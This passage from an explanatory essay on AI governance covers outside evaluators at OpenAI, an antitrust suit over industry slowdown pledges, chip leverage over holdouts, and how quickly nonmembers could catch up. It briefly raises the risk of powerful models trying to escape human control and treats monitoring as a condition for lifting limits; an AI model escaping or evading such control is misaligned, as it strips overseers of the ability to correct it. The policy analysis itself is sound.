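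This group is smaller than the one at Seoul and has made a somewhat deeper commitment, but the first results are mixed. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them good choices but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. Auditors also need something they can measure, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Auditors can more easily check how much computing power a company used than whether its model is safe.

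Companies that agree to slow down also face an antitrust risk that governments don't. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

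The suit affects how deep a private agreement can safely go. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that companies could adopt individually, which may be legally safer. But a company that does so gets no promise from its competitors in return, as with the earlier pledges to pause. A government could solve this by imposing the same limit on all of them by law, at least within its own borders.

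### Outsiders, holdouts and time

Advanced chips are the best benefit that members of an AI agreement could withhold from nonmembers. They become obsolete quickly, so a country can't stockpile enough of them to stay competitive for long. But threatening to withhold them works best against countries with no chip industry, and few of those have developers near the frontier. China is building its own industry, and has more reason to do so the longer others refuse to sell to it. A coalition of democracies that denies China chips from the start would have little left to threaten it with later. The proposed US-Chinese halt would avoid this problem by making China a founder, and would then use both countries' markets and technology to attract everyone else.

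OpenAI's proposed limits would give companies a reason not to sign, unless governments or large customers penalised those that refused. A company that stayed out would lose nothing under the proposal and could win customers from those that stayed below the limit.

How much one absent developer matters depends on the commitment. Incident reports are useful even if some companies never file any, and precautions against losing control help even if only some companies take them. Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance a year of a disastrous loss of control. If four of them cut that to 0.5 percent, the total risk falls from nearly 10 percent to about 4 percent. A halt is different, because the fifth developer can continue until it builds what the others gave up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in around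 six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

By those estimates, founders might also have little time to deepen an agreement. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades, and notes that the nuclear agency adopted its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, at least thirteen years after its founding. Washington and Beijing could begin risk reduction sooner. But if they took as long to deepen it as Washington and Moscow took to reach on-site inspections, the AI they wanted to limit would probably exist long before they finished.

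Founders can save some time by preparing verification before they agree on limits. A chip registry would be useful under MIRI's halt, Belfield's agreement or a slower pace agreed among companies, and governments could create one before deciding which they want. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how the company divides its computing power and how much of its research is done by AI. If other developers published the same figures, governments would have a baseline for measuring a later slowdown.

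They could also decide in advance when the commitments will become stricter. Pachocki wants the industry to specify a first limit and what companies must achieve before exceeding it, such as a better way to monitor what models are doing. If companies signed such terms now, they would not have to negotiate again each time a model approached a limit, when the leading company would have the most to lose by stopping.
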